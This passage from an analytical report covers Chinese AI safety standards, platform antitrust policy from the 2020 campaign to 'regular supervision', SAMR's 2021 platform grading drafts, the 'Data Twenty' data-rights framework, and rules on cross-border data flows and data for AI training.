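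Standards can help poorer countries more directly than declarations. A regulator without its own laboratory could accept a test result from elsewhere if it trusted the standard behind the test. But whoever writes the standard decides what counts as safe, and may write it to suit products that companies in their own country already make.

CAICT also led the work on the *AI Security and Safety Commitments* of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), whose members pledge to support high-quality development through a high level of safety. The 2023 Initiative is mainly addressed to governments, so these commitments fill a gap by covering the companies that build AI. They rely on self-regulation, though, so a company that breaks its promise risks embarrassment more than punishment.

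According to the World Internet Conference (2026), CAICT said at a forum in April 2026 that mainstream large language models around the world still had "15 to 30 percent of safety-related issues" to address. It is unclear whether this is a share of tests failed or of known problems left unsolved, so the figure can't be used to compare countries. CAICT was, however, describing safety as a problem for developers everywhere, including in China. In its January 2026 safety report, CAICT said that global governance of AI safety was gradually becoming more systematic and practical.

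Cheng's article connects the domestic law to these efforts, arguing that an AI law should be flexible, keep in step with international trends, and give China legal support when it takes part in making rules abroad. The scholars' draft goes further by applying to AI activities outside China that may affect its national security, public interest or citizens' rights. The EU's Act also applies to foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output. A developer in a third country could then have to comply with both Chinese and EU law, regardless of UN recommendations.

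## Internet platforms and data

Xin has no known article or interview on internet platforms or data. A 2023 article on data governance in the journal 人民论坛·学术前沿 may be Xin's, but this is unconfirmed. The closest substitutes are Xin's colleague Li Qiangzhi on platforms, who discussed a new government plan on state television in June 2026, and CAICT's reports on data.

A platform here means a company that runs an online service where other people trade or meet, such as a shopping site, a food delivery app or a social network. It sets the rules for the merchants and couriers who depend on it. It also collects a lot of data about them and their customers, so platform regulation and data regulation overlap.

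### From the 2020 campaign to regular supervision

China's Anti-Monopoly Law took effect in August 2008, but for the next twelve years the antitrust authorities did not publicly penalise any Chinese internet company. Large platforms often bought or merged with other firms without notifying the regulator, even though the law required it.

This changed in December 2020, when the Central Economic Work Conference, the annual meeting at which China's leaders set economic priorities, called for stronger antitrust enforcement and an end to the "disorderly expansion of capital". In 2021 the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) fined the shopping company Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan and the food delivery company Meituan 3.4 billion yuan for forcing merchants to sell only through them. ChinaTalk's *Where does China's digital economy go from here?* adds that many companies received fines of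 500,000 yuan for unreported mergers, and that Tencent had to give up exclusive music rights.

The leadership changed direction on 29 April 2022, when much of the economy was under COVID lockdown. The Politburo said that the government should finish the campaign, begin "regular supervision" (standing, predictable oversight) and bring in specific measures to support platforms. A ChinaFile discussion that May pointed out that the language was too vague to show what would change in practice.

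The campaign took another year to wind down. According to *平台经济* (2023), a stockbroker's research note, financial regulators fined the payments company Ant Group and its subsidiaries 7.12 billion yuan on 7 July 2023. The regulators said platforms had corrected most of the serious problems in their financial businesses, and that regular supervision would replace the concentrated clean-up. Two days before the fine, Zhejiang, the home province of Ant and Alibaba, had published 25 measures to help platforms grow.

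Liu Hang and Wu Hemao's *如何把握平台经济“常态化监管”的重点?* gives the most useful account of what regular supervision might involve. They point out that a platform company both seeks profit and organises a market, so its interests sometimes match the regulator's. They therefore recommend different tools for different problems. If a food delivery company misuses customers' addresses, strict rules on personal information should apply. If restaurants buy fake reviews, the regulator can work with the company, which also wants to stop them. If the company forbids restaurants to use a rival, antitrust law should apply, because the company gains from the harm.

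Since 2025, policy has supported platforms while paying more attention to how they share their gains. At the December 2025 economic conference, Xi Jinping called for platforms, the merchants on them and workers to prosper together, as Cui Huaqian noted in *锚定共赢构建平台经济良好生态* (2026). In the 2026–30 five-year plan, the government promises to promote the "innovative and healthy development" of the platform economy. Local governments also have good reason to support platforms. In Tianjin, 194 leading platform companies took in 640 billion yuan in 2025, according to China National Radio's *平台经济迎来新风口* (2026).

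A draft set of ten rules on subsidies by food delivery platforms came out in June 2026, within a day of the plan that Li discussed, which covers cooperation between large, medium and small firms from 2026 to 2028. In CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨平台经济，如何再创新？* (2026), Li said that this cooperation follows from how platforms make money and that the government did not invent it. Large platforms control access to customers and have the technology and infrastructure, while small firms are the most active innovators and provide most of the services. Li called the relationship "rather fragile" and said the plan was meant to strengthen it through joint work on technology, shared rule-making and more open access to resources.

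Li's remarks explained a plan the government had already published and were vague about conduct. A restaurant and a delivery app need each other, but the app can lose one restaurant far more easily than the restaurant can lose the app. More cooperation won't change that unless the restaurant has an alternative or a regulator to complain to.

Xiao Jiangping, a competition lawyer at Peking University who appeared on the same programme, argued more specifically that large, long-running subsidies make companies compete on price alone instead of quality, favour whoever has the most money, and squeeze small merchants. He also thought that very low prices for everyday goods could spread through the economy and undermine efforts to revive growth. These concerns are reasonable, but newcomers also use subsidies to persuade people to leave established apps, as JD.com did in 2025 when it challenged Meituan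 in food delivery. A strict limit on subsidies could protect small restaurants in the short term but leave them with fewer apps to choose from later.

### The 2021 draft for classifying platforms

On 29 October 2021, at the height of the campaign, SAMR proposed a general system for deciding which platforms should carry the heaviest duties. Its *Guidelines for Internet Platform Categorization and Grading (Draft for Comment)* (2021) first sorts platforms by function into six categories (online sales, everyday services, social networking and entertainment, information, finance, and computing), then grades them by scale and influence. A platform must pass all four tests in a column of the table to receive that column's grade. Platforms that qualify for no column count as small or medium.

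| Test | Super platform | Large platform |
|---|---|---|
| Active users in China in the previous year | At least 500 million | At least 50 million |
| Range of business | Core business in at least two categories | One outstanding main business |
| Market value at the end of the previous year | At least 1 trillion yuan | At least 100 billion yuan |
| Power to restrict merchants' access to consumers | Very strong | Strong |

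Suppose a company runs a food delivery app and a payment service, which fall into two categories, everyday services and finance. Last year it had 600 million users, and at the end of December investors valued it at 900 billion yuan. Officials judge that its power over restaurants is very strong. The company passes three of the tests for a super platform but fails on market value, so it is a large platform. If its share price is 12 per cent higher a year later, it becomes a super platform, even if it treats restaurants the same way.

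The example shows a weakness in using market value, which changes with interest rates and investors' moods as well as with a company's power. The fourth test is much closer to what a competition regulator should worry about, but the draft gives no way to measure it. Still, most companies could have used the numbers to work out in advance how they would be treated, which is rarely possible under antitrust law.

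A companion draft set out the duties. It would have barred the largest operators from favouring their own services over those of merchants, and from using merchants' private data from the platform to compete with them. The second ban would have helped, for example, a seller of phone cases whose sales figures show the platform which designs to copy.

SAMR does not appear to have issued a final version of either draft, most likely because they came too late. The Politburo called for an end to the campaign six months after SAMR published them, and a new list of duties for the biggest companies would have suggested that it was continuing. In 2023, Chen Bing and Zhang Haodong were still urging the government to classify and grade platforms, as part of their proposals in *常态化监管下平台互联互通的实施路向* for making rival services work with one another.

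### Size, conduct and innovation

The economist Huang Yiping was one of the better-known academics arguing for a lighter approach. Peking University set up a task force of more than 20 researchers on platforms in June 2021, and Huang presented its findings that November, less than three weeks after the SAMR drafts, in a talk translated as *Presentation of PKU's half-year research on China's "platform economy"*. In a commentary the following spring, he argued that governance should strengthen platforms' capacity to innovate. *Boosting, not Bashing, the Platform Economy* (2022), by the university's National School of Development, justified this on the grounds that platforms had given China its first chance to follow an industrial revolution closely and stay near the front of new technology.

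Chen Hongmin, an economist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who also advises the city government, reviews about ten years of Chinese platform policy with Chen Zhihong and Yang Yunpeng in *中国互联网平台的反垄断监管*. The Chinese government first had to decide what kind of industry platforms belonged to. It then regulated them separately from the traditional firms they were fighting with, and later turned to strict antitrust enforcement against the biggest platforms. The three recommend that the government be lenient on size and strict on conduct.

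The economic case for leniency on size is good. A delivery app becomes more useful to diners as more restaurants join, and to restaurants as more diners join, so a successful platform tends to grow large without doing anything wrong. Splitting it up would take away some of what its users value. But a rule on conduct usually takes effect only after the harm has started. According to SAMR's decision, Alibaba had imposed exclusivity on merchants since 2015, but SAMR did not fine it until 2021, too late to help rivals that had failed in the meantime. This delay is the best argument for a few fixed duties on the largest platforms, as in the 2021 drafts.

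Huang's and Chen's positions can be combined in some cases. Alibaba's ban on merchants selling on other sites made it harder for a new site with better ideas to attract sellers, so strict enforcement there would help innovation. The two positions are more likely to conflict when a platform uses profits from a dominant business to pay for research. The regulator would be patient under Huang's principle, but under Chen's it would ask how the company earned the money. Li's remarks fit either view, since Li accepts large platforms as a normal part of the economy and wants them to share more with smaller firms.

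### Data as a factor of production

A factor of production is a basic input that an economy needs to make goods and services. Wang Xinlei (2020) of Xinhua's economic information service reported in *中央发力数据要素市场培育* that in April 2020 the Party leadership and the State Council listed data as the fifth factor, after land, labour, capital and technology. Treating data as an input like land gives the state a reason to create a market for it, settle who may sell it and decide how to share the income.

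However, data is hard to sell. An official of the state planning agency told Pan Jie (2022) of Xinhua that data is intangible, is not used up, and can be copied without limit at almost no cost, so the old rules on property and trade do not fit it. For example, two companies can use the same sales records at once. A seller also can't easily show a buyer what is in a dataset without giving some of it away, or get the data back if the buyer breaks the contract. Many companies therefore prefer to keep their data to themselves.

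The planning agency led the drafting of a policy to deal with this, the *Opinions of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council* (2022), widely known as the "Data Twenty" after its twenty measures. The authorities released it on 19 December 2022. It largely sets aside the question of who owns data and divides control into three rights, which Peng Siyu (2022) listed in the China Securities Journal:

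- the right to hold data resources
- the right to process and use data
- the right to market data products

A haulage company might hold years of records from its lorries. It keeps the first right and gives an analytics firm the second by contract. The analytics firm combines the records with weather reports and uses the third right to sell a traffic forecast to city governments. The haulage company earns a fee and keeps its records, which the cities never see.

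This works well when one company has clearly produced the data. It is less clear on a delivery app, where the restaurant cooks the meal, the customer supplies the address and the app records the order. The policy calls for breaking up "data monopolies", but if the app counts as the lawful holder of all these records, the first right could strengthen its position. The policy is also a statement by the Party and government without the force of a statute, so a restaurant that wanted its order history from an app could not simply sue under it.

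*Creating a state-led market*, a brief from the EUISS, the European Union's foreign policy research institute, finds that China, like the EU, Britain and the United States, is trying to balance innovation, security, privacy and surveillance. Watanabe Mariko (2022), in *中国のデータガバナンス*, judges that national security is likely to come before individual rights across a wide area, but credits the Chinese government with intervening to promote competition where platforms keep data to themselves.

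CAICT had pointed out the main gap a year before the Data Twenty. Its *大数据白皮书* (2021) said that China had a basic framework of data law, but that the basic systems and market rules for circulating data were still exploratory. This is weak evidence that CAICT influenced the policy, because the leadership had already asked for a data market in April 2020 and anyone working on one would have noticed the missing rules. After the policy appeared, CAICT's *数据要素白皮书（2023年）* (2023) praised it for establishing the main structure of the system. The white paper also covered practical matters such as letting companies record data as an asset in their accounts and authorising firms to run services based on public data.

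The government is one of the largest holders of data, but its departments often refuse to share it with one another. New regulations in 2025 are meant to fix this by building a single national system for sharing government data, according to China Brief's *New Rules Advance Data-Based Governance System*.

### Sending data abroad

Companies have three main routes for exporting personal data under Chinese rules: passing a security assessment by the CAC, signing a standard contract with the foreign recipient, or obtaining certification. Ye Chuanxing and Yan Wenguang, in *论中国数据跨境制度的现状、问题与纾困路径*, argue that these routes are poorly coordinated with each other and with international rules, so companies spend a lot on compliance without getting the results they expected. Watanabe adds that the government has wide powers to intervene and treats foreign and domestic parties differently.

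The CAC relaxed the system in March 2024. Most companies can now export ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people a year without using any of the three routes. They need a contract or certification for up to a million people, and a security assessment above that. The limits are lower for sensitive data such as medical records. Free-trade zones can publish a "negative list" of data that still needs these procedures and let the rest leave freely. Zhejiang released one in 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025).

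In *全球竞争格局下的中国特色数据跨境流动治理方案研究*, Xu Wanxiu and Zuo Xiaodong (2025) describe the result as a distinctively Chinese balance of security and development that could serve as a model for other countries. The 2024 changes partly address the complaint about cost. They help much less with "important data", a category defined by its possible effect on national security or the economy, because a company may not know whether its data qualifies until an official tells it.

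### Data for AI

CAICT connects data and AI most directly in its *数据要素发展报告（2025年）* (2025), which came from its cloud computing and big data institute, not Xin's. The report says that the rapid development of Chinese large models has made the need for high-quality, specialised data more urgent than ever, including data that combines text with images or sound. It adds that AI makes existing data more valuable, because large models can sort documents and recordings that were previously too expensive to organise. For instance, a hospital with thousands of scanned case notes could make them searchable for researchers.

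Cheng Ying's proposal to let developers train on copyrighted works without payment is meant to ease the same shortage. But it is hard to reconcile with the Data Twenty, which is based on the idea that people will supply more data if they can earn money from it. If an AI company can train on a publisher's journals for free, the publisher has less reason to prepare a clean, well-labelled version for sale. Free use would help developers most with material that is already usable, but payment is more likely to produce the specialised data that CAICT says is missing.
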